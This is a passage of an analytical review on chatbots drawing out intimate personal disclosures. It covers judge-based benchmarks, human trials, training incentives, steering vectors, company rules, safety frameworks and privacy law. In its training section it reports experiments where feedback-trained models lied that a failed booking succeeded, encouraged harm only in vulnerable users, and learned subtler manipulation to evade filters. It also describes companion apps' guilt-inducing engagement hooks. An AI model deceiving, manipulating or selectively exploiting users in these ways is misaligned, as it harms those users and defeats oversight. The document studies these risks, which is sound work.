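Hundreds of thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so these benchmarks use language models as judges. Judges are more reliable for facts than for feelings. The software that Zhan and colleagues used to find personal details agreed with a human coder at 0.82. On the same scale, agreement was only 0.427 when Liu and colleagues had judges classify how a companion behaved in each turn. Their five human raters couldn't reproduce the labels for the deepest disclosures either. If people disagree about which disclosures are deepest, adding judges won't resolve the disagreement, so a test should give the most weight to things that people can identify consistently, such as a diagnosis or a debt.

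The other judges did better when checked against people. HUSH-Bench's judge matched human labels for 92.1% of 600 replies. AnthroBench uses three judges from different companies and counts a behaviour only if two of them detect it. These judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

Judges can also favour models like themselves, and three of the four models in the main TraDE experiments served as its judges. A constant bias would largely cancel out in comparisons of a model with itself after different histories, but it could distort the comparison with human supporters.

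One judge should grade the model's questions without seeing the answers, and another should grade the answers without seeing the questions, as far as the answers still make sense alone. A judge who sees both could decide that a question was intrusive because the answer was intimate, and so create a connection that isn't there. A similar problem appeared in the real conversations Liu and colleagues studied, where the link between trust and depth was strong when one judge assessed both sides together but mostly disappeared when the assessments were separate.

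### Trials with people

A trial with people has to measure disclosures they may regret, but it can't fully warn them in advance, because participants who know that a chatbot will try to extract their secrets will guard them. Zhan and colleagues therefore withheld the real purpose until the debriefing, when participants could withdraw themselves and their data without penalty. An ethics board approved the plan. The researchers encrypted the data and ran the models on the university's own computers so that no company received the conversations.

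A milder approach is to describe the study without mentioning privacy. Cao and colleagues recruited people for interviews about empathy in chatbots and first raised privacy during the interview. That works for learning what people think, and the interviewees could see what each question was about before deciding whether to answer. In a trial of elicitation, however, people learn the purpose of the questions only after answering them.

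Debriefing and deletion repair only part of the harm. Zhan and colleagues offered participants the chance to withdraw immediately after the debriefing, but someone might regret a disclosure a week later, so researchers should keep the offer open for as long as they can identify the participant's record. They could also show participants what the chatbot collected, since people may not remember everything they said. Deletion doesn't help if a researcher has already read the conversation, and the participant's relatives never agreed to appear in it. Researchers should also stop the trial and offer help from a person if someone discloses danger to themselves or others.

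Using existing conversations avoids deceiving new participants but creates other problems. Liu and colleagues trained their simulator partly on licensed logs from a companion service, with identifying details removed. They let only project staff read the text and excluded conversations about acute crises. This exclusion protects people at their most vulnerable, but the simulator never learned how such people talk. A model could therefore pass the test and still draw out too much from people in crisis.

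The safest option is to plant the secrets, as HUSH-Bench does with its invented people. In a human trial, researchers could give each participant an invented background that includes, say, a hidden debt, and pay a bonus if the debt is still secret at the end. Researchers would then know the true answer without recording anyone's real private information. But losing a bonus doesn't feel like being embarrassed, and participants wouldn't feel the relief of confiding a real secret. Planted secrets are best for capability runs, where the chatbot is trying to extract information and the risk to participants is greatest. When the chatbot has its default instructions, researchers can let people bring their own everyday problems and tell them clearly who will read the conversation, though this will make some of them more careful.

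## How training and product design can limit elicitation

A chatbot can become good at drawing people out even if nobody who built it wanted that. Companies first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly. If users prefer warm replies, or if a company rewards long conversations, training strengthens whatever produces them. Personal questions may well make replies warmer and conversations longer.

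### How ordinary rewards could favour elicitation

There is fairly good evidence that rewarding approval encourages flattery. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when raters favour affirmation, models learn to equate supporting someone with agreeing with them. It cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that made its models too flattering. Cao and colleagues quote the company's April 2025 admission that an updated GPT-4o had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

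There is less evidence on questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared questions in which a model seemed curious with similar questions in which it didn't. Users' replies to the curious questions showed more engagement and curiosity, although the result varied between datasets. The study counted behavior such as asking a question in return as engagement, so it doesn't show that users disclosed more.

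A reward for time spent is also the same whether users stay for good reasons or bad ones. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave, including sending messages such as "I exist solely for you". It includes an experiment designed to find out whether people who stay do so from enjoyment, curiosity, guilt or anger.

The last step, that people who feel validated disclose more, is mostly conjecture. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) states that users who feel understood are more likely to disclose more, but it cites earlier work for this claim, and its own data are public Reddit posts. Nobody seems to have trained a model on approval or engagement and then measured whether people disclosed more to it.

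The closest experiment is reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). It started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Simulated users gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies users liked, then repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

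Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, the model also sometimes lied that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes ignored the failure and asked the user for more information. Those questions didn't help the user, so they are the closest this experiment came to unintended elicitation, though trip details are not very intimate.

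In another version, most simulated users rewarded good advice and a few rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background notes implied that those few were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treat everyone else normally. If elicitation worked the same way, a model might closely question only lonely users, and an average over all users would hide it.

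Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, and the model was given plain clues about who was vulnerable, so the experiment shows that this behaviour can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in commercial training.

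### Relationship-seeking at five strengths

A company might want to set the strength of a social trait deliberately, rather than risk rewards strengthening it by accident. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and measured how people responded.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which represents a direction in which the activations can move. The researchers add a multiple of it at one layer:

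new activations = original activations + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To find v, Kirk and colleagues used about 15,900 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a more distant one. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made distant replies more likely. Relationship-seeking behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure by the model and signs that it was invested in the user.

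The researchers applied the vector to a large Llama 3.1 model at five strengths, from λ = −1 (most distant) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). In a preliminary study, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the model seemed. Their ratings rose linearly with λ, and the model's replies stayed coherent.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering but are easier to undo. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, those that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

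For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, with about 400 people at each strength. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory. The table shows how much higher people scored the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) than the distant ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100.

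| What people rated | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

Liking and attachment both peaked when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Turning a very effusive model down halfway could therefore make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimate that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their model at λ = 0.28. A company that increased the trait from there would be moving towards the level at which liking and attachment peaked.

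In the first of the 20 daily sessions, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the last session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the distant ones more engaging. A company that chose between models based on first conversations would therefore overestimate how much its users want the relationship-seeking one.

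Attachment did not fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking ones, even as people felt less understood. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so the study's ending may partly explain it. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, those who had used a relationship-seeking version were no more inclined to seek AI companionship than the others, whereas four weeks of daily use did increase that inclination.

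The trial shows that a developer can hold a social trait at a chosen strength, and that users found the distant versions just as helpful. It provides much weaker evidence about disclosure. The only measure was how much people agreed with a statement about feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and Kirk and colleagues don't report what people told the model. Comfort is a poor substitute for that record, because in the five-day DeepMind trial a difference appeared in counts of what people wrote but not in their own ratings. Comfort was also high at every strength, averaging 68, and the topic affected it more than the steering did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 6.7 points higher than those who debated policy, and that gap more than doubled over the month.

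The trial also can't show which behaviour to limit, because the vector changed many at once, including some the researchers weren't targeting. In their checks, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) similarly found that training models for warmth made them more sycophantic. To test disclosure directly, researchers could build a vector from pairs of equally warm replies in which only one reply asks an unnecessary personal question, then count the personal details people disclose to the model at each strength.

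### Writing a training target

Developers can also train models by rewarding them for asking the right questions. *Learning to Clarify* and similar work show that models can learn to ask better questions, but developers first have to define "better".

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) offers a pattern for this. It gives a judge model a written list of "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. They include withholding part of an answer as a teaser and telling the user that the chatbot has been waiting for them. The rubric makes an exception for users who have explicitly asked for a companion. A rubric for elicitation could be just as specific, with a score such as:

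reward = H + aN − bU − cP

H is how helpful the reply is. N is the number of facts the model asks for that the task needs, with each fact counted once so that the model gains nothing by asking twice. U is the number of intimate questions the task doesn't need, and P is the number of times the model presses after a refusal. The weights a, b and c set how much each counts.

The formula deliberately leaves out how much the user discloses. If the reward fell whenever a user confided something, a model could get a higher reward by changing the subject when someone mentioned a bereavement. It would learn to avoid disclosures that users volunteer, which the training was not meant to prevent. *RPS* (2026) instead aims to obtain as much factual information as possible, including facts a user may prefer to withhold, so every extra disclosure counts as success.

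Deciding what information a task needs is the hardest part. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that language models are poor at predicting the least information a task requires. They tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have left it out. More capable models could also do the same work with less information, so a list of needed facts may include too much after a company upgrades its model. Doctors, benefits advisers and other experts would have to write and revise the lists for sensitive tasks.

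Rewarding needed questions matters because models may otherwise ask too few. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers removed details from requests and trained models to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The training made the questions much more useful. But when the models could decide when to stop, they got between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer answers per conversation than when the number of questions was fixed to suit the number of missing details. A blanket penalty on questions would make them ask even fewer.

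Personal questions can improve advice. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), models advised ten invented people in 30 situations, first without answers to the models' clarifying questions and then with them. The answers made the advice more useful and better suited to the person. But software looked up the answers in each person's profile, so the study didn't test whether real people would be embarrassed by the questions or refuse to answer them.

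A rule that chatbots must deal with a user's concern before asking anything would be easy to check, but it would not rule out unnecessary questions. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, participants who felt that a chatbot asked for too much generally preferred this order. But the trial's "user-benefit" chatbots had instructions to follow it, and they were collecting data for a dishonest operator.

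A model might also avoid the penalty by guessing instead of asking. It could say that the user must be having trouble at home and wait to be corrected. The chatbots with memory got details from simulated users in a similar way, by treating earlier hints as fact. Williams and colleagues' experience with filtered training data makes this kind of workaround a realistic worry. The rubric should therefore count a leading guess as a question, and developers should test the finished model for excess disclosure. That test can reveal a problem even when no single reply breaks a rule.

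### Two conversations that a crude penalty would spoil

If a developer penalises every question about health, feelings or relationships, the model may fail to ask about suicide when it should. In an invented conversation, a man asks how to close his bank accounts and cancel his phone contract so that his sister won't have to, and adds that he has found a home for his dog. A model trained to avoid intimate questions might list the steps for closing the accounts and wish him well. Together, these details are possible warning signs, so a better reply would ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. If he says yes, the model would ask whether he is in immediate danger and help him reach a crisis line or someone who can be with him.

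Penalising every intimate question could train a model to leave out questions it needs to ask. Suppose a rater scores a reply without such a question 6 out of 10 for helpfulness and a reply with it 7. If each intimate question lowers the score by 2 points, the scores become 6 and 5, and training favours the reply without the question. If a needed question raises the score by 1 point instead, the scores are 6 and 8.

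In the second, more ordinary conversation, a woman with a sore back asks how much ibuprofen she can take. The model with the crude penalty gives her the dose from the packet. But she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. A better model asks whether she takes any other medicines or has had a stomach ulcer, and explains why it is asking. It has no need to ask how her illness has affected her marriage. When she mentions the warfarin, it tells her not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist who knows about the warfarin agrees.

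If a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen but would rather not list her other medicines, the model can name the main ones that make it risky and let her check for herself, which gives her the same protection without any disclosure. This approach works for many medical questions, and training could reward it.

This target works less well for the man with the dog. If he brushes the question off, a strict rule against pressing would stop the model from returning to it, even though the danger hasn't passed. The target needs a narrow exception for signs of immediate danger. The model could then say it is still worried, ask again and offer help from a person. Developers would have to define those signs carefully, since almost any sad message could otherwise justify more questions.

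### What the companies' published rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", but this single general sentence doesn't specify which personal questions a model shouldn't ask. The document also encourages models to ask clarifying questions when they might misunderstand a request.

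The rules on emotional reliance are more specific. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to reliance on the assistant. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. If there are signs of serious risk, the model should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI also says that requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret need extra care. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT should therefore hear that they could tell a person too. OpenAI revised the guidance on relationships with teenagers again in August 2026.

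OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Keeping to this would remove one pressure that could favour elicitation, but not the pressure to win users' approval, because users may sincerely like a chatbot that asks too much.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does but can't turn it against users, and Claude should refuse to help with illegal actions against users, such as unauthorised data collection. That would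 cover a chatbot built to steal identities, but it is less clear how it applies to a lawful dating app that asks for more personal information than it needs.

A rule's effect depends on its rank as well as its wording. OpenAI's models follow developers' instructions unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it, and even hints from context can override the lowest-ranking rules, called guidelines. The section on real-world ties has the highest rank, so a developer can't override it. If OpenAI wrote a rule against unneeded intimate questions but made it a guideline, a developer could override it with one line in the system prompt. The malicious chatbots in the extraction trials got their instructions through system prompts. Neither company's rules bind someone who downloads another developer's model and retrains it.

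Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI says training can lag behind the rules, can accidentally teach something else, and can never cover every situation. The company has published tests that measure how well its models follow them. It also sometimes changes a specific behavior directly. In March 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser-style phrases at the end of replies, such as "You'll never believe…". The announcement gives no figures, and it is unknown whether users disclosed less afterwards.

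### Warnings before sending

Product designers can also help users disclose less. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* tested a panel that appears when someone tries to send a message containing personal details. The panel highlights names, addresses, dates of birth and similar items. The user can replace each one with a label, a false value or something more general, or send the message unchanged.

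Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for an hour without the panel, then for an hour with it one to four days later. In the first session they concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy, but in the second they took more steps to protect information, both through the panel and by editing the text themselves. The study examined the students' reasoning through recordings, chat logs, a survey and comments they made while working. It did not aim to estimate the size of the effect. Everyone used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change, and the researchers' tasks supplied the personal details.

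The researchers also designed the panel not to flag health and financial details, so that they could see whether students protected these unprompted. It would have flagged the name of the insomniac woman's husband but not the news that her marriage was ending. An earlier tool, Casper, does warn about sensitive topics. But a warning that appears after someone has typed a confession comes late, because the chatbot has already asked the question and the person has already decided to answer.

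A notice beside the question could tell users, before they answer, that answering is optional and what the answer is for. This might work, since most people in the trial by Zhan and colleagues gave no information on a form they could skip with a button, though the button may not be the reason.

### Settings for empathy and questions

Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 chatbot users, who wanted more control over when and how a chatbot expresses empathy. They wanted different amounts of empathy in different situations, so no single default could suit them. ChatGPT already lets users adjust its style and warmth, but neither the interviews nor OpenAI's notes show how such settings affect disclosure.

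In the steering trial, people liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best, and those also produced the most attachment, so many users might choose the setting that makes them most attached. A separate setting for how many personal questions the chatbot asks would be more precise. Users could then choose a warm chatbot that asks only what it needs to know, or a brisk one that asks a lot to help them think something through. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving people the same chatbot with different settings and comparing their excess disclosure.

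### Limits on when a chatbot raises a memory

A chatbot that never brings up something the user confided earlier gives them fewer occasions to add to it. Guo and colleagues used interviews with users of AI companions to design Reconsider, a procedure a model follows before using anything it remembers. The model checks whether the memory is still true, whether the user has closed the subject, whether the memory adds anything, whether there is a reason to use it now, and how much of it to use. It then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks permission first.

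The researchers tested Reconsider on 80 scenarios with five models, which gave 400 pairs of replies with and without the procedure. Two judge models preferred the replies with Reconsider, one by a net 15 percentage points and the other by 23. But the advantage for the GPT and Claude models could have been due to chance, and the judges' scores varied depending on which company's model wrote the reply. No users rated the replies.

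Users may not agree on the right limit either. One interviewee wanted the companion to ask before every use of a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what it kept. Several were annoyed when a companion failed to use something they had deliberately told it. One praised a companion for asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet. A very strict limit would have prevented that question, because it was personal and drew on memory.

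A stricter method is to put a separate filter between the model and the user. *Where the Evidence Lives* describes a companion that continually generated possible unprompted messages and a filter that selected which ones to send. Of the 19,734 possible messages triggered by a memory, the filter passed 123, or 0.62%, and users answered 22 of those within an hour. Users answered 22.4% of all unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of the companion's replies to user messages.

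A gate can block almost every message, and users didn't respond to most of the messages that got through, perhaps because they were busy or didn't want to talk. The figures don't measure whether the gate blocked the right messages. A gate that let through only one question a week, about a dying parent, would have a high blocking rate, but that question could draw out more intimate disclosure than a hundred remarks about the weather.

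## Whether it should count as a dangerous capability in company policy and law

Companies can choose whether to limit how their chatbots ask personal questions, but safety frameworks and laws could make it harder to choose not to. In a safety framework, an AI company names capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will add when a model reaches it. If companies treated drawing out intimate disclosures as a dangerous capability, they would test for it before releasing a model and add safeguards if the model reached the threshold.

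### Manipulation in the current frameworks

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not set a threshold for eliciting personal information in their main safety frameworks. The nearest category is harmful manipulation, which they treat differently.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where Google would expect additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends measuring both how well a model's manipulation works and how often the model attempts it.

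Confiding a secret is a kind of behaviour, so elicitation could in principle count towards Google's threshold. A chatbot that got officials to reveal security arrangements might reach it. One that got thousands of people to confide that their marriages were failing probably would not, unless somebody used the information to do harm on a very large scale.

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability that don't include persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

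OpenAI included manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but gives no levels for it, although it gives three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion, none of which resembles a chatbot that collects secrets for blackmail.

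Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for manipulation. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on social effects. It does assess its models for harmful manipulation under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

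The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess, though companies set their own thresholds. The definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It gives particular weight to personalised targeting, conversations with many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

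| Framework | Does it track manipulation? | Threshold | Does it cover elicitation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Yes, provisionally | Large changes in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | Only if it leads to harm on that scale |
| OpenAI | Yes, outside its main framework | None yet | Not named, and unlike its examples |
| Anthropic | Yes, outside its scaling policy | None in the scaling policy | Not in the scaling policy |
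| EU code | Yes | Each company sets its own | As a step towards personalised manipulation |

The code could also cover elicitation because it requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and it mentions privacy and the protection of personal data as areas to consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and elicitation may not be. The chatbots that collected personal information in the study by Zhan and colleagues ran on freely available models from 2024, two of them small.

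### The case for the label

The public debate has mostly been about persuasion. When OpenAI stopped tracking it, one critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. Much of the argument for tracking persuasion also applies to elicitation.

A human confidence trickster can win the trust of only a few people at a time. A chatbot can talk to everyone who opens the app, and each extra conversation costs its operator very little. Even a low rate of abuse can then add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a malicious app has a million users, that its operator defrauds one in a thousand of them using what they disclosed, and that each victim loses $2,000:

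total loss = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × $2,000 = $2 million

People may also not notice that a chatbot is drawing intimate disclosures out of them. The ratings participants gave the sympathetic chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues are some evidence of this, but not proof. If companies can't rely on complaints to find such chatbots, testing the model matters more.

Elicited information can also be used for fraud, blackmail or persuasion. The EU code treats personalised targeting as a concern, which implies that a system first learns about a person and then uses that information to influence them. The evidence on tailored persuasion is mixed, but fraud and blackmail don't depend on tailored persuasion being effective.

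Disclosure is also hard to undo. Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace, a diagnosis can't be taken back once an employer knows it. The EU code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that make a risk more serious.

### The case against it

The obvious objection is that the harm is too small to qualify. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that a model materially contributes to and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. At the rates in the illustration, the malicious app would need 500 million users to cause losses that large. Those losses would also come from many separate frauds, which might not count as one incident. If a framework treated every serious consumer harm as catastrophic, its testers would have less time for each one, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its scaling policy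 narrow.

Supporters of the label can reply that averages hide the most harmful disclosures. One engineer's description of a security flaw at a power station, or one official's account of a secret operation, could matter more than a million ordinary disclosures. This is the most plausible way for elicitation to reach the severity that the frameworks require. But none of the extraction trials tested it, and people with important secrets usually have training and rules that might make them harder to draw out.

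A second objection is that users often want to talk about intimate things. A model that can't get a guarded person to talk would also struggle to draw out someone who is afraid to say they are being abused. But a dangerous-capability label doesn't require a company to remove the capability. OpenAI describes the categories it tracks as dual-use, meaning they have both good and bad uses, and says it invests in safeguards so that people can have the benefits. A company could keep a model's ability to draw people out and restrict who may instruct it to collect private facts.

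An AI safety researcher told Fortune anonymously that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than, say, the risk of a model helping someone make a chemical weapon. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

Elicitation is somewhat easier to measure than manipulation because researchers can count excess disclosure, but a trustworthy test still needs human participants. A company can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and release testing wouldn't remove models already downloaded.

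The last objection is that policy should target what companies and criminals do with the data. If nobody may sell a confession, use it for advertising or keep it for long, it matters less how the chatbot obtained it. This argument is persuasive for companies that obey the law, but less so for thieves. Even a careful company can lose control of its records, so some of the risk begins when the person answers the chatbot.

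On present evidence, elicitation of ordinary personal information would fit better in a lower tier than biological weapons. Google's framework already has such a tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but below the severe level. Google uses it for weapons and misalignment, and says it may add others. Under a tier like this, a company could test whether a model, when instructed, can get accurate private facts from people who have a reason to withhold them. The case for a higher tier would become much stronger if a trial showed that a current model was much better than a skilled human at getting such facts from people who hold dangerous secrets.

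### What EU law covers

A law can govern the questions a chatbot asks, the records it keeps or the use of those records. Most privacy law concentrates on the records and their use.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) partly covers collecting, keeping and reusing intimate disclosures. Under its principle of data minimisation, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Collecting counts as processing, so a chatbot designed to ask for unnecessary details can break the rule as soon as it records an answer. The company must also have a legal basis for keeping the data and can't freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose.

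A rule that allows only the questions a product's purpose requires has a weakness, because the company states the purpose. A tax assistant has no good reason to ask about a user's sex life, but the company behind a companion app can say that the app's purpose is to know the user well, which makes almost any question look necessary. Regulators can object that such a purpose is too vague, but they would have to argue about what companionship requires.

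The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies generally need the person's explicit consent to process these, unless another exception applies. The categories only loosely match how intimate a disclosure is. The woman in the invented exchange gives health data when she mentions her insomnia. Telling the AI that her marriage is ending is more intimate, but that doesn't obviously fall into a special category.

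In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. Its failings included inadequate age checks and the lack of a proper legal basis for processing users' data. The case did not establish how many personal questions a companion app may ask.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the conversation itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

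Deciding to tell a secret could count as such a decision. A chatbot that pretended to be a therapist to get blackmail material would be a clear candidate for the ban. Ordinary follow-up questions would not be, even if they drew out more than the user intended to share. A regulator would also have to show what the person would otherwise have done, and couldn't do that from a transcript alone.

### US state laws on companions and therapy chatbots

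New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, comes close to describing elicitation. It defines a companion partly as a system that asks unprompted, emotion-based questions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law uses these features only to determine which products it covers, and doesn't restrict them. Operators must regularly tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm.

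California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide procedure, and operators must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, such as reminders to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Neither state's companion law limits how many personal questions the chatbot asks an adult, how long the company keeps the answers or whether it uses them for advertising. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes other state laws as also dealing with user safety and what companies must tell users.

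Laws on mental health chatbots go further. A Utah law in force since May 2025 restricts how suppliers of these chatbots use what people tell them. Suppliers may not use a person's messages to choose or customise advertisements for other products and, with some exceptions, may not sell or share those messages or identifiable health information. An Illinois law of August 2025 restricts the conversations themselves. Companies can't offer therapy by AI there, and licensed professionals can't let an AI system conduct therapeutic conversations with their clients. Both laws depend on what a product claims or appears to be, so a company might avoid them by selling companionship instead of treatment.

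Some general state privacy laws fill part of the gap. Maryland's, for example, allows a company to collect sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary for a product the consumer requested, and bans selling that data. As with the GDPR, how much this restricts a companion app depends largely on which data the app needs to work.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares Chinese and American policy on artificial intimacy. It describes the American approach as leaving people to decide for themselves, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. That fits much of what New York and California require, but not Utah's limits on advertising.

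### China's ban on drawing out personal information

Of these laws, only China's explicitly covers something like elicitation. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 bans providers from generating content that "induces or extracts" personal privacy or personal information. The same clause covers state, work and trade secrets.

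It is unclear how much this covers. The law firm's word "induces" could include any leading question. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the measures, uses two verbs that mean roughly "draw out" and "obtain by fraud". A narrow reading would cover only trickery, while a broad one might cover an AI companion that asks how someone's divorce is going.

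The broadest reading can't be right, because other articles require providers to ask for a user's age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also recognise when a user is in extreme distress and respond, which may involve asking about it. The measures even encourage companionship services for elderly people. Regulators will probably have to distinguish questions that serve the user from those that serve the provider.

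Article 16 requires providers to protect conversations with measures such as encryption and to let users copy and delete them. It bars providers from passing conversations to third parties without clear consent or a legal reason, and from training models on sensitive personal information in those conversations without the user's separate consent.

The measures apply only to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are not covered unless they do the same. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's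 life or health. A large company could easily afford these fines, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover matters such as training data, crisis handling and protection of minors. The measures don't specifically require providers to test how much personal information their chatbot draws out, so a company could complete an assessment without measuring what Article 8 bans.

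| Rule | Asking | Storing | Using |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Indirectly, through limits on collection | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act's bans | Only manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | No | Under the same test |
| New York and California companion laws | No general limit for adults | No | No |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | No | No | Yes, for sharing and advertising |
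| Illinois therapy law | Yes, in therapy | Confidentiality of therapy records | Not for advertising |
| China's measures | Yes, with unclear reach | Yes | Yes, for sharing and training |

### A companion app that sells advertising

Suppose a man uses a company's free companion app. After a few friendly conversations, the app asks him about loneliness, money and how he copes. He says that he has been drinking alone since his divorce and is three months behind with his rent. The company keeps these answers and uses them to choose which advertisements he sees in the app, and a week later it shows him one for a high-interest loan.

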